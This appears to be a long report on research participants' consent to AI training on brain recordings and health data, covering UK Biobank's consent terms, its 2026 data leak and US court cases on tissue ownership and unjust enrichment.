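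### Did the need for labels protect participants?

If Hanley and colleagues are right about labels, then labels once made up for some of the vagueness in consent forms. A patient who had agreed to "future research" could have roughly guessed where a seizure recording would end up. When models are pretrained without labels, patients can no longer rely on that guess.

But the old protection was weaker than this suggests, because researchers could add labels later. The Temple team marked six types of event in its recordings, three of them abnormal brain signals and three background activity or noise. Researchers could also take labels from the neurologists' reports, about 12% of which mentioned stroke and 87% of which contained the letters "epilep".

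Other labels come with the data. The Temple team recorded which EEGs came from the same patient, and a developer could use that information alone to train a system that recognizes people by their brain activity. Patients who came in for an epilepsy test would not have expected that. Hanley and colleagues describe students using public brain datasets for coursework and competitions, and amateurs building small applications with them, well before foundation models arrived. Open licences permitted all of these uses.

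Developers also still need labelled data after pretraining. The surveillance firm that Hanley and colleagues imagine would probably need some recordings labelled for stress or attention. Chen and colleagues' tests suggest that a pretrained model would not greatly reduce the labelling needed, since pretraining helped very little when labelled examples were scarce.

A narrower version of the argument still holds. A firm that wanted to detect stress once had little use for unlabelled epilepsy recordings, but they can now help pretrain its model, and the firm only has to label its own data. Many more participants can therefore contribute to products that have nothing to do with their study.

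A record of someone's choice in a psychology experiment already contains the answer that a model has to predict, so the need for labels never protected participants from having their data used to train AI. The main obstacle to training on these records was converting 160 sets of files into one format. Binz and colleagues did that by hand, and anyone who downloads Psych-101 can now skip it.

### Combining data collected on different terms

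Developers of brain foundation models combine data collected under many different terms. Hanley and colleagues describe a model trained on epilepsy recordings that patients gave for medical research, EEG from a meditation app whose users accepted broad terms of service, and data from a study of treatments for cognitive decline. If the developers release that model to the public, it is unclear which terms should apply to it.

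This already happens. Zyphra released ZUNA under a different licence from those of OpenNeuro's and Temple's datasets. Hanley and colleagues also mention Neurosity, a start-up that makes brain-sensing devices and released a model trained on Temple's recordings, probably together with data from its own device. Hospital patients, research volunteers and customers may have had very different expectations, but their recordings can all be used to train the same model.

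Developers could avoid the problem by training a separate model for each set of terms, but they would lose much of the benefit of pooling the data. They could also apply the strictest terms to everything, which Hanley and colleagues suggest as an interim default. This is not simple, because terms differ in more than strictness. One form may limit the field of research, another may rule out companies, and a third may require a contract with every recipient. Releasing a model for anyone to download could break all three.

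To apply any such rule, a developer must first find out what the terms were. Licences are fairly easy to check, and Shahi and colleagues listed them for all 77 of their redistributable EEG datasets. Consent terms are harder to find because the consent form often stayed with the original researchers. Archives could attach a standard description of the consent to each dataset, but standard descriptions are rare even for more basic facts. Hanley and colleagues cite an analysis of 11.4 million biological sample records in two large repositories, which found that most descriptive field names and values followed no standard.

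A developer who obtained every consent form would still have to interpret them. Hanley and colleagues quote one that asks people to agree to "future research on health and disease". A model that cleans up EEG signals for hospitals probably qualifies. It is much less clear whether the model still qualifies once its developer releases it for anyone to adapt.

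## Can someone consent to uses nobody has foreseen?

People can't weigh up a use that nobody has described to them, but they can agree to let somebody else decide about it later. Many biobanks rely on broad consent, in which participants allow unspecified future studies within stated limits and a committee judges each study. Philosophers disagree about whether this counts as informed consent. A practical weakness is that participants depend on the committee to set clear limits and make researchers keep to them. UK Biobank, which holds health data on half a million British volunteers, has had trouble both setting clear limits and enforcing them.

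### What does each form of consent ask people to decide?

Biobanks and ethicists have several alternatives to broad consent, which differ in how much participants decide, how often they decide, and how much work the biobank has to do.

| Form of consent | What the person decides | When | What the biobank must then do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | Whether to join one described study | Before every study | Contact everyone again for each new use | High cost, and many people never reply |
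| Blanket | Whether to allow any use at all | Once | Nothing more | No use can ever break the agreement |
| Broad | Whether to allow a field of research under a committee's oversight | Once, with a right to withdraw | Check every project against the limits | Vague limits or weak enforcement |
| Tiered | Which categories of use to allow | Once | Record the choices and filter the data for each project | New uses may not fit any category |
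| Dynamic | Which uses to allow, with the chance to change their mind | Throughout, usually online | Announce new uses and apply people's changes | People stop logging in |
| Meta-consent | How they want to be asked about each kind of use | Once, then as often as they chose | Run several forms of consent side by side | Complexity, and people must still sort uses that don't exist yet |

Suppose a company asks a biobank for EEG from an old sleep study to train a general-purpose AI model. Under specific consent, the biobank would have to write to everyone who took part, which can be hard. When UK Biobank tried to contact all its participants in spring 2026, after a data leak, it could reach only about 425,000 of the original 500,000 (Oversight Committee of UK Biobank, 2026). About 57,000 had died, 10,000 had asked it not to contact them again, and it had no valid contact details for another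 9,000. The emails and letters took ten days to send, and they only gave people news, whereas a request for consent would have needed an answer from each person.

Tiered consent would let participants refuse commercial use and so keep their recordings away from the company. But a university could train the same model as a non-commercial user and release the weights under a licence that allows the company to sell them. A separate tick-box for AI training would close this gap, but someone would have had to think of including it when the study began.

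Under dynamic consent, participants would see the company's request in an online account and could turn it down. This suits people who want to follow what happens to their data. For everyone else, the biobank has to decide how to treat a missing reply. If it counts as a yes, the company may get most of the recordings because people no longer read the messages. If it counts as a no, researchers lose data from many people who would have been happy to help.

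Under meta-consent, participants choose in advance which kinds of research they want to be asked about, which is meant to spare them unwanted requests. A participant might let the biobank decide on university research but ask to approve every commercial project. The biobank would then need a working system for each preference.

In 2025, Barnes and colleagues proposed "demonstrated consent", which would use generative AI to help participants understand proposed uses and a blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter, to track their data. In *Selling Ethics*, Beck, Brown and colleagues (2025) agreed that participants should get real-time updates and more privacy. But they argued that Barnes and colleagues had not examined the proposal's components closely enough, and that it read like an attempt to sell the technology. In the case of the sleep study, an AI assistant could tell participants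 that a company wanted to pretrain a model, but not what people would later use the model for, because the company wouldn't know either.

Biobanks could also combine these forms of consent. *Conditional trust as a driver of public engagement*, a study of South Korea's national biobank project, suggests using broad consent for most research and asking participants again, or at least notifying them, in special cases such as commercial applications, highly sensitive data and significant changes in how researchers use the data. A company training AI on old brain recordings could easily meet all three criteria. This seems the most practical of the alternatives, although somebody still has to decide which cases are special.

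### Is broad consent informed?

The philosophers Heather Widdows and Sean Cordell, early critics of the language of consent in biobanking, pointed out that neither the biobank nor the participants know what the future studies will be, so nobody can give informed consent to them in the usual sense. *Consent and its discontents* (Barn, 2025) sets out this criticism and adds the philosopher Onora O'Neill's argument that people always consent to an action under some description, and that consent under one description does not extend to another. A patient who agrees to "a blood test" has not clearly agreed to have their blood tested for HIV. Likewise, someone who agrees to "health research" has not necessarily agreed to an insurer's risk analysis, even if a committee later classifies it as health research.

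Defenders of broad consent can reply that people often hand over decisions without knowing what those decisions will be. Someone who appoints a relative to make medical choices for them cannot foresee the choices, but knows who will make them and for what purpose. *The biobank consent debate* (2019) argues that broad consent does not infringe participants' moral right to control how others use their samples and data. The argument depends on how people ask for and give permission in social life. A person who gives a friend a spare key, for instance, has exercised control over their home, not lost it. If this is right, broad consent does not have the problem that meta-consent is meant to solve.

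The defenders are right that an agreement to delegate can be informed. Participants can know who will decide, within what limits and how to leave, without knowing anything about any particular study. They therefore need accurate information about the arrangement itself, and O'Neill's point applies fully to that information. If a biobank describes its limits one way and applies them another, participants have delegated something other than what they intended.

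Delegation also requires somebody to delegate to. An open archive such as OpenNeuro has no committee to judge later uses, so participants whose scans go there have given something much closer to blanket consent. The philosophical case for broad consent therefore does little to justify AI training on openly shared brain data. (US regulations define a formal version of broad consent, with its own list of required information.)

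Biobanks often ask people to consent once to sharing their future health records as well as their current ones. In *Reconsidering Open‐Ended Consent for Biospecimen and Health Record Research*, Rothstein, Rajasekaran and Dove (2025) warn that people might readily share what their records contain today without realizing that later entries could be stigmatizing or embarrassing. They argue that reasonable limits on these future disclosures would protect privacy without impeding research.

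A brain recording stays the same, but researchers may learn to get more out of it. Someone who shared an EEG in 2010 could not have known what a model could infer from it in 2026. As with records that gain new entries over time, participants agree to share information about themselves that nobody can yet describe.

### Do participants want to decide?

Many UK Biobank participants seem content to leave decisions to the biobank. The best evidence comes from a study that began with a dispute over old consent forms. UK Biobank wanted to use tissue that National Health Service (NHS) laboratories had kept after biopsies and other procedures. Participants had given the biobank access to their medical records, but the consent form did not mention tissue. The regulator, the Human Tissue Authority, believed that people should not be surprised by what happens to their contributions. About half of the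 respondents to a biobank survey had not realized that medical records might include tissue, so the authority thought UK Biobank might need further consent.

Thompson, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *The research relationship*, asked participants what they thought in 12 focus groups with 94 people between November 2022 and August 2023. Ten groups met in person, in England, Scotland and Wales, and two met online. Each lasted about 90 minutes and included activities such as discussing an imagined skin biopsy and what researchers might do with the stored cells.

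Most participants saw no important difference between data and tissue in their medical records, and they did not want UK Biobank to ask them again. Some could not remember agreeing to share their records and weren't bothered by this. Participants worried that repeated requests would cost money, slow down research and inconvenience people so much that they left the study. They also thought the biobank was better placed than they were to judge which projects were ethical. "Choose your researchers carefully and let them get on with it," one said. Thompson and colleagues conclude that participants see consent as the start of a relationship, and that maintaining that relationship matters more than the exact wording of an old form.

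This is good evidence that some people delegate willingly, but it may not represent all half a million UK Biobank participants. Those who joined the discussions were unpaid volunteers, so they were probably among the biobank's more enthusiastic supporters, as Thompson and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers worked for the biobank's own Ethics Advisory Committee, and a member of its staff attended every session to answer questions at the end. The discussions centred on tissue and medical records, and people who are comfortable with a stored biopsy may feel differently about a company training AI on their data.

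Their trust also depended on what they had heard. Participants mentioned seeing no significant criticism of UK Biobank in the media since joining. The last group met in August 2023, and three months later the British newspaper *The Observer* reported that the biobank had shared data with insurance companies.

### What did UK Biobank's participants sign?

UK Biobank recruited people aged 40 to 69 between 2006 and 2010. Participants gave permission for long-term storage and use of their samples and health information for "health-related research purposes", including after they died or lost mental capacity. The consent form described the biobank's purpose as supporting research into preventing, diagnosing and treating illness, along with "the promotion of health throughout society". The biobank also promised to seek further consent for anything outside the original agreement.

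The participants knew that companies might use their data. But one leaflet described these companies as "looking for new treatments", and another referred to pharmaceutical and other health-based companies that might help to identify new treatments. UK Biobank's governance documents also require research to be in the public interest. As in most broad consent, participants accepted a field of research and trusted the biobank to decide what belonged in it.

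The collection now includes brain scans, and researchers have already used some of them to train AI. BrainLM, one of the brain foundation models that Hanley and colleagues cite, was trained mostly on UK Biobank's fMRI data. A university-led project like this fits the consent form fairly well if its purpose is to study health. The form gives much less guidance about a company using the same scans for a consumer product.

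### Were insurers part of the agreement?

*The Observer* reported that insurers had obtained the data to develop AI systems that assess risk and predict people's health. Rory Collins, the biobank's chief executive, replied the same day, emphasizing that the data were de-identified, that participants had consented to commercial research, and that the insurers' projects were health-related and in the public interest (Metcalf and Sadowski, 2024, *Asserting the public interest in health data*).

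De-identification does not address the objection of people who don't want to help insurers at all, so the reply to them rests on consent and the public interest. UK Biobank argued that research which assesses disease risk more accurately is clearly health-related, and that it might identify risky behaviour that people could avoid. This is a reasonable defence of the research, but it does not address what insurers do with the results. Metcalf and Sadowski point out that when an insurer discovers a new health risk, it also discovers a financial risk that it has every reason to avoid. The insurer can then use data from other sources to apply the finding to customers who never joined the biobank.

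UK Biobank once took companies' motives into account. In an FAQ it later removed from its website, it said it was "virtually impossible" that a tobacco industry application would meet its requirements. It had good reason to be suspicious, because tobacco companies had used research on the genetics of lung cancer to distract from the harm done by smoking. Metcalf and Sadowski don't claim that insurers manipulate science in this way. Still, if a company's interests can disqualify its research, UK Biobank needs to explain why the insurers' interests did not count against them.

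Barn argues that the consent was flawed before any insurer applied. The leaflets' examples of commercial use all concerned treatment, so participants had no reason to expect insurers or ancestry-testing companies such as 23andMe, which accessed the data twice in 2022. Participants could have asked for more information, but they would first have had to think of these uses. UK Biobank could have mentioned insurers, since respondents to an early consultation on its rules had raised concerns about insurance research.

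One leaflet did mention insurers, to reassure participants that insurers would not receive any individual's information. UK Biobank meant information that could identify someone. But approved researchers work with de-identified records of individual people, so UK Biobank's reading seems to depend on adding the word "identifiable" to the promise. Participants could quite naturally have taken the leaflet to mean that insurers would get nothing.

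UK Biobank says its leaflet and consent form made clear that approved researchers could come from all types of academic and commercial organizations. The documents do allow commercial use in general, but Barn has the better case on whether participants understood what that included. That case rests on the wording of the documents and the public reaction, not on a survey of what participants believed.

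Barn also argues that some projects fell outside UK Biobank's purpose altogether, and so broke the terms of consent even if the consent itself was valid. This is harder to settle because "the promotion of health" and "the public interest" have no precise definition, and UK Biobank decides what they cover. An independent council used to watch over these decisions, though critics called it toothless. UK Biobank has since replaced it with an in-house Ethics Advisory Committee, and an in-house Access Committee handles contentious applications. Participants can withdraw if they disagree with a decision, but they can't overrule it.

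### When approved research leads somewhere else

Other uses only became controversial after the research was over. In 2015, a researcher obtained UK Biobank data to study the genetics of traits such as height and cognitive ability. He later co-founded Genomic Prediction, a company that screens embryos for couples having IVF. It now screens only for disease risk and considers height and cognitive ability too controversial. Another company, Heliospect Genomics, got access to UK Biobank data in 2023. According to Barn, undercover reporters found that it claimed to have helped parents select embryos for predicted intelligence, with a possible gain of more than six IQ points.

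The researchers used machine learning to build such predictors from participants' genetic data. Like a pretrained brain model, the finished predictor can serve purposes that nobody mentioned in the application. Barn argues that participants who gave their data for health research would be unlikely to agree to this use, and that stricter limits on research may be the only remedy.

Specific consent would not have solved this either. Even if UK Biobank had asked every participant in 2015 about a study of the genetics of cognitive ability, it could not have told them about a company that did not yet offer its service. To control how a study's results are later used, a biobank has to put conditions on the results as well as on the data.

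Barn's simpler suggestion for improving consent is to give participants examples of controversial uses as well as appealing ones. UK Biobank could still do this for its existing participants, who could then decide whether to stay.

Some funders have started to make commercial use more explicit in consent forms. According to Cancer Research UK's *Data science* (2026), the charity updated its policy in April 2026 to require studies it funds to state in their consent clauses that they may share samples and data with organizations inside and outside the UK, including commercial ones, for other health-related research. The charity worked on the wording with patient representatives, research nurses and the Health Research Authority, which oversees health research in England. It is testing the clause this year on awards from its Clinical Research Committee and strongly encourages other grant holders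 to use it.

Cancer Research UK argues that consent forms are often so narrow that researchers can't tell whether they may reuse the data. With broad consent, they could combine small studies, check each other's findings and train AI to find patterns, while recruiting fewer new patients. The charity also wants forms to be explicit about who may use the data, why, and which details, such as names, will never be shared.

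Telling participants that "commercial organizations" may use their data for "health-related research" is clearer than telling them about companies looking for new treatments. But participants still wouldn't know what kind of company might use the data, or for what product. "Commercial organizations" covers both a drug company and an insurer, and "health-related research" could lead to either a seizure detector or a general-purpose AI model.

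### How did participants' data end up for sale?

Even a clear limit protects participants only if the biobank can enforce it. On 14 April 2026, an anonymous researcher emailed UK Biobank to warn that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace owned by the Alibaba group. Staff reviewed more than 160 listings. Most offered either help with analysis or statistics that anyone could download, but three appeared to offer records of individual participants. One advertised data on all 500,000 participants, including coded diagnoses.

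UK Biobank's Oversight Committee traced the data to approved projects at Chinese hospitals. The lead researcher at one hospital reported that a postgraduate researcher who was not registered on the project had used a colleague's account, and the lead researcher at another reported the same of a temporary employee. The source of the third listing was still unclear when the committee reported in June. Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data. But the committee warned that it had relied heavily on what the hospitals told it and had little opportunity to check it.

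People exported the data through a known gap in UK Biobank's controls. Since 2024, UK Biobank had required most researchers to work on its data on an online platform instead of downloading them. The platform blocked downloads of the original files but let researchers export their results, and nobody checked whether a file of "results" was really a table of participants' data. The committee believes that in all three cases people modified the data before exporting them, presumably so that the files would pass as results.

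In July 2025, Barn suggested that UK Biobank consider a system like Finland's Kapseli, which prevents researchers from exporting data. In March 2026, a month before the leak, the privacy campaign group medConfidential warned in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* that the platform seemed to lack output checks.

UK Biobank also knew this and was already preparing to buy an automated checking system. It had agreed with NHS England and the government in 2025 that family doctors' records would not go onto the platform until the checks were in place. The health service could therefore insist on better protection before handing over these records, but participants had no such bargaining power over the data already on the platform.

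Older copies are an even larger problem. From 2012 until the change in 2024, researchers could download most types of data to their own computers, under a contract that required them to delete the files when their project ended. About 1,500 institutions were allowed to do this. According to the Oversight Committee, about 700 institutions have failed to confirm that they deleted the data. Other researchers have accidentally published participants' data on sites such as GitHub along with their analysis code. UK Biobank can complain to whoever signed a contract, but it can't use the contract to find the copies.

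Ethics review could not fill this gap. According to the Health Research Authority's *Our response to concerns over UK Biobank data* (2026), an ethics committee approved the biobank as a whole in 2021, and the biobank then decided which researchers to admit. UK Biobank relied on hospitals and universities to supervise their staff. Participants had delegated decisions to UK Biobank, but it could barely monitor the thousands of people who had to follow its rules.

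In *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026) argue that checking applications in advance could not have prevented the leak, because it happened after UK Biobank had approved the projects. They want biobanks to keep monitoring how researchers use data, with closer oversight for riskier uses, which may include training AI models. They also warn that researchers can turn to insecure workarounds when controls are slow and awkward, so a stricter system has to be reasonably easy to use.

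### How did participants react?

By 22 May 2026, 276 participants had asked to withdraw and 158 had confirmed it, fewer than one in 2,500 of the people the biobank could contact. Earlier, the press story about insurers had led to 31 withdrawals, and press reports about researchers in China using the data had led to 166.

These low numbers suggest that most participants still accept the basic arrangement, or at least don't object strongly enough to leave. They don't show that participants approve of insurers using the data. Many may have missed the story in *The Observer*, and someone who dislikes one use but values the rest can only accept everything or leave. In the original consultation, some people wanted the chance to opt out of individual studies, but UK Biobank did not offer this.

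UK Biobank's Oversight Committee found that the timing of the biobank's messages about the leak was the largest source of dissatisfaction, because some participants heard about it from the media first. The government announced the leak in Parliament on 23 April. The biobank published a statement on its website at about the same time, but did not start emailing participants until five days later. This fits what Thompson and colleagues heard in their focus groups, where people who thought of consent as the start of a relationship expected the biobank to tell them when something went wrong.

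In *A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins* (2026), Collins apologized and stressed that the data did not contain names, addresses, dates of birth or NHS numbers. Inoue and Viberg Johansson question whether such reassurance is enough when people also worry about who has their data and what for. Participants had agreed to let approved researchers study their health, and a buyer on Xianyu would have broken that agreement even without identifying anyone.

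### What changed after the leak?

UK Biobank shut the platform to everyone on 23 April and banned the hospitals it had linked to the listings. The Oversight Committee then made nine recommendations, and the board accepted them all. They include a dedicated security team, a review of how the biobank admits researchers, audits to confirm that institutions have deleted old downloads, and a way to contact all participants on the same day. Most importantly, the biobank must check files before they leave the platform. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre welcomed the move to prevent downloads because it addressed a "structural vulnerability that was built on trust".

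In July the government published its own guidance, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026). Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026) explains that the guidance relies on the "Five Safes", a framework that covers the data, the projects, the people, the settings in which they work and the outputs they take away. UK Biobank had already adopted this framework before the leak, but it had interpreted "safe outputs" as reviewing researchers' publications, which would not stop someone from exporting a table and selling it.

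Enforcement was slow and expensive. UK Biobank estimated that checking every file by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, so it wants an automated system. It first told researchers that the platform would probably reopen in early May, and some missed deadlines for theses and funded projects while they waited. UK Biobank's *UKB-RAP* (2026), a later notice to researchers, set out a gradual reopening from September, at first without downloads of results. Manual checks would follow later in the year and automated ones by early 2027. Only researchers and institutions that had met their obligations, including deleting old data, would regain access.

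The reopening was then delayed again. According to *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), by the Chinese news outlet Caixin, Collins announced on 22 October that an outside security company had cleared the platform, but UK Biobank was still waiting for approval from the government and the bodies that control NHS data. The University of Manchester's notice for a 16 December event, *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), describes the dataset as reopening in stages, with new rules on what researchers can take away.

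AI models will make those rules harder to write because a file of trained weights is neither a table of participant data nor an ordinary scientific result. A researcher may have good reasons to publish the weights, but the Oversight Committee sees a "reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt a model trained on UK Biobank's data to reproduce some of that data, and it has asked for an urgent review. Until UK Biobank decides whether a model may leave the platform and on what terms, participants won't know how far their consent to health research extends to AI.

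## Do people own their tissue, and would the same rulings apply to recordings?

Biobank participants who object to how a company uses their data can usually only withdraw. If they owned the data, they could demand them back, refuse to lend them or charge for them. Several patients and families have claimed rights like these over cells and blood, but US courts have mostly rejected the idea that people own tissue they have left with doctors or researchers. Judges have been more willing to let people sue a doctor for hiding a financial interest, or a company for unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit that fairness requires it to pay for or give back. Unjust enrichment also fits brain recordings in a commercial AI model better than other claims do. The claim would be strongest for hospital patients whom nobody asked for consent, but even they would probably win very little money.

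### The patient whose doctor patented his cells

In 1976, John Moore went to the UCLA Medical Center for treatment of hairy cell leukaemia, a rare blood cancer. His doctor, David Golde, told him his spleen had to be removed. According to Moore's later complaint, Golde had already arranged to keep parts of the spleen for research. For almost seven years after the operation, Golde had Moore travel from Seattle to give blood and other samples, and let him believe the visits were only for his health. Golde and a colleague used Moore's white blood cells to create a cell line, a population of cells that keeps dividing in the laboratory. The university patented it in 1984, and Golde received shares in a company that wanted to develop it.

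In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), the Supreme Court of California rejected Moore's claim for conversion, the civil wrong of treating someone else's property as one's own. The majority found no earlier case in which a patient still owned cells after their removal, and state law already limited what patients could do with them. They also reasoned that the patented cell line was different from the cells in Moore's body because scientists had worked to create it. Their main worry was the effect on research. A person can commit conversion without knowing it, so a scientist who received cells from a colleague in good faith could still owe the patient money, and the majority thought every sample would carry this risk.

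But the court let Moore sue Golde for hiding his plans. A doctor who asks for consent to a procedure must disclose any personal research or financial interest that might affect their medical judgement. This duty comes from the doctor-patient relationship, so it did not cover Golde's colleague or the companies, who had never treated Moore.

Justice Stanley Mosk, who dissented, thought this remedy would rarely help anyone. A patient would have to prove that they would have refused the procedure after proper disclosure, and few people with leukaemia would refuse an operation because their doctor might profit from it. The duty also let patients refuse but gave them no share of the profits, and the companies that made the most money might owe nothing. Mosk was right about these problems, and they would be worse for brain recordings, because the companies that train models on them have usually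 never met the participants.

### The families who helped to find a gene

Canavan disease is a fatal genetic disorder that mainly affects Ashkenazi Jewish families. From 1987, parents of affected children and several non-profit groups gave the researcher Reuben Matalon tissue samples, money and help finding other families. He isolated the gene, and his employer, Miami Children's Hospital, patented it and began charging for genetic tests. The families sued, saying they had expected the discovery to remain freely available.

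Judge Federico Moreno dismissed most of the families' claims in *Greenberg v. Miami Children's Hospital Research Institute, Inc.* (2003). He held that they had no property interest in tissue and genetic information they had given voluntarily. He also declined to require researchers to disclose their economic interests, as Golde should have disclosed his. He reasoned that researchers would have to keep checking whether new developments required disclosure, and that donors might gain "dead-hand control" over the direction of research.

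Moreno did let the families continue with their claim for unjust enrichment, because they had worked with Matalon and invested in his search for the gene as well as donating samples. The two sides settled later that year, before a trial could decide whether the hospital had been unjustly enriched. The families got part of what they wanted. Scientists looking for a cure could use the gene for free, but the hospital could still collect royalties on tests from licensed laboratories.

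Most participants in brain studies do much less than the Canavan families did. Someone who wears an EEG cap for a few minutes would struggle to argue that this was a research partnership, but a volunteer who spends dozens of hours in a scanner so that researchers can tune a speech model has a better argument.

### Can donors take their samples back?

William Catalona, a urologist, built a large collection of prostate tissue and blood at Washington University in St. Louis. When he moved to Northwestern University in 2003, he wanted to take the samples with him, and about 6,000 participants signed forms asking the university to release theirs. The university sued to establish that it owned the collection, and eight donors joined Catalona in opposing the suit.

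In *Washington University v. Catalona* (2007), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit ruled that the donors had made gifts of their tissue. Missouri law requires intention to give, delivery and acceptance for a gift, and the judges found all three in the consent forms and in how the donors handed over their samples. This was the first federal appeals court ruling on research participants' ownership of their tissue, according to Wayne State University's *Court ruling favors school in Catalona case* (2007). The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in January 2008.

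Under the consent forms, participants could withdraw at any time. The court took this to mean that they could stop taking part and give nothing more, but could not reclaim their samples or send them to another university. A court will look at the terms of the form, even though many people would probably expect more from a right to withdraw.

Catalona's conduct weakened his case. Washington University in St. Louis notes in its account of the ruling that he had signed agreements accepting its ownership of the samples, and had routinely ordered staff to destroy samples to make room for new ones without telling the donors. The judges found this hard to reconcile with his argument that the samples belonged to the patients.

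The case was about which university could keep the samples. Nobody accused Washington University of using them for something unrelated to medical research, so the court did not have to decide whether someone who receives a gift for research may use it for another purpose. Participants would most want a court to answer this question about AI training.

### When people object to what researchers studied

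The Havasupai, a small tribe who live in and near the Grand Canyon, had a dispute of this kind. In the early 1990s, members gave blood to researchers from Arizona State University because they wanted to know why diabetes was so common in the tribe. The consent form was broader and referred to "behavioral/medical disorders". Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the migration of the tribe's ancestors. The migration research contradicted the tribe's account of its origins. Members found out about the studies in 2003, after one of them attended a student's presentation at the university.

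The tribe and some of its members sued in 2004, arguing among other things that they had not given informed consent to these studies. A trial judge dismissed the suits because the plaintiffs had not given the state proper notice of their claims, but an appeals court revived them in 2008. In April 2010, the university's governing board agreed to pay 41 members $700,000, an average of about $17,000 each, and to return the remaining blood.

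Because the case settled, no judge decided whether the form's broad wording outweighed what people thought they were signing up for. Participants in brain studies face the same uncertainty when they sign a form about "future research" after a conversation about epilepsy or memory. The Havasupai could collect their frozen samples, but returning an EEG file would achieve little if hundreds of people had already downloaded it.

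### When the state keeps the sample

US hospitals prick almost every newborn's heel and put drops of blood on a card to test for serious diseases. Without asking parents, Texas began storing the cards in 2002 and let researchers use some of them. In 2009 a group of parents sued state officials in *Beleno v. Texas Department of State Health Services*. They relied on the US Constitution, including its protection against unreasonable searches and seizures. The state settled that December and agreed to destroy more than five million cards.

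Parents who bring a constitutional claim don't have to show that anyone made money from the blood. The Constitution mostly restricts governments, though, so a research participant might be able to bring such a claim against a state university that took recordings without permission, but not against a private company that later downloaded them. A volunteer who agreed to be recorded would also find it hard to argue that the recording was a seizure.

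In Minnesota, nine families succeeded by relying on a state genetic privacy law instead. In *Bearder v. State of Minnesota* (2011), the state's supreme court ruled that health officials needed written consent to keep or use newborns' blood for anything beyond the screening programme. The families did not have to prove they owned the blood, because the law protected the genetic information in it.

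### The Lacks family and the drug companies

Henrietta Lacks, a Black woman from the Baltimore area, went to Johns Hopkins Hospital in 1951 with cervical cancer. While she was under anaesthetic, a surgeon cut two pieces of tissue from her cervix for research, without her knowledge. She died that October, but her cells became HeLa, the first human cell line that could grow indefinitely. Scientists shared it freely around the world, and it contributed to the polio vaccine and IVF.

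In August 2023 Henrietta Lacks's estate sued Ultragenyx, a company that develops drugs for rare diseases. Ultragenyx uses HeLa cells to produce the modified viruses that carry new genes into patients' cells, and according to the estate, it licensed this technology to another drug company in a $200 million deal. The estate's only claim was unjust enrichment, and it did not accuse Ultragenyx of stealing anything.

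Ultragenyx asked Judge Deborah Boardman of the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland to dismiss the suit. In *Lacks v. Ultragenyx Pharmaceutical, Inc* (2024), she considered only whether the estate would have a plausible claim if everything it alleged were true. She found that it would. In Maryland, a plaintiff has to prove that:

1. they gave the defendant a benefit,
2. the defendant knew about the benefit, and
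3. it would be unfair for the defendant to keep the benefit without paying for it.

A benefit can be any kind of advantage, and it does not have to pass directly from one party to the other. Boardman held that the HeLa cells were a benefit because they came from Lacks and were now valuable to Ultragenyx. She held that the profits from the cells were not a separate benefit, though they might help to show what the cells were worth. She reached these conclusions without deciding whether Lacks still owned her tissue after its removal, which she called an open question in Maryland and most other states.

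Boardman cited the *Restatement (Third) of Restitution and Unjust Enrichment*, a summary of the law that US judges often follow, in support. In one of its examples, a doctor notices that a patient's blood is unusually valuable and secretly sells leftover samples for $25,000. The patient was not hurt and cannot sue for conversion, but can recover the $25,000. In another example, a local pharmacy sells its customers' data to a national chain in violation of their privacy rights, and the customers can recover from either business. The pharmacy example is especially useful for participants in brain studies because it involves the sale of data, not physical material.

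To meet the knowledge requirement, a defendant only has to know that it received the benefit, not who provided it. On fairness, the estate alleged that Ultragenyx knew how doctors had obtained the cells, had acknowledged this on its website and had never paid the family.

### Ultragenyx's objections

Ultragenyx argued that it might have bought the cells in good faith. The law generally protects someone who pays real value for something without knowing that another person has a claim to it. Boardman replied that the company could raise this defence later and that, in any case, the estate had alleged that Ultragenyx did not pay real value and knew of the estate's claim. She also rejected the argument that the estate had to show a separate wrong by Ultragenyx, such as theft or fraud.

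The company argued that its business was too remote from an operation in 1951 for it to be liable. Boardman held that remoteness can reduce how much a defendant has to pay but does not defeat the claim. She cited a Restatement example in which a man opens a cave to tourists, knowing that 30% of the part on show lies under his neighbour's land. He owes the neighbour 30% of the cave's profits, but nothing from the hotel he built nearby for visitors.

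Caprice Roberts, a law professor who co-wrote briefs on unjust enrichment in the litigation, told Law360 that the estate should get a remedy if it proves the facts it alleges (*Henrietta Lacks Family Still Seeks Justice For Immortal Cells*, 2024). Ultragenyx says the family sued the wrong defendant, because Johns Hopkins scientists gave the cells away. It also denies profiting from HeLa cells or selling a consumer product made from them.

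Maryland allows three years to bring a claim for unjust enrichment, normally counted from when the plaintiff knew or should have known about the wrong. Ultragenyx argues that the family waited decades to sue, pointing to a 1997 documentary in which Ron Lacks, the grandson who represents the estate, mentioned consulting lawyers.

The estate's answer relies on an unusual Maryland law. An out-of-state company cannot use the time limit as a defense if its business in Maryland requires it to register and it has not done so. Ultragenyx was not registered when the estate sued. Boardman found that the estate had plausibly described enough local business, including employees in Maryland and research at Johns Hopkins, for the rule to apply.

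Ultragenyx tried again to end the case early, but Boardman (2025) refused in March 2025, in *Lacks v. Ultragenyx Pharmaceutical, Inc*. The following month, the federal appeals court declined to intervene and gave no reasons. The estate still has to prove that Ultragenyx did enough business in Maryland. It has overcome the time limit so far because the company neglected its paperwork, which has little to do with tissue, and most participants in brain studies could not rely on a similar lapse.

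### Settlements without answers

Other companies have settled. Thermo Fisher Scientific, a laboratory products company, settled in August 2023, shortly before the estate sued Ultragenyx. The estate sued Novartis and Viatris together in August 2024 and asked for the "full amount" of their profits from the cells, according to Fierce Pharma's *Novartis settles 18-month-old lawsuit from estate of Baltimore woman*. Novartis settled in February 2026, after 18 months of asking for more time without ever filing a response to the suit, according to Jenna Greene's Reuters column *Novartis quietly settles Henrietta Lacks suit as family's legal push gains steam*. Insurance Journal's *Viatris Settles Lawsuit Over Use of Maryland Woman’s Cells in Drug Research* (2026) reports that Viatris settled in March, on terms that prevent the estate from bringing the same claim again.

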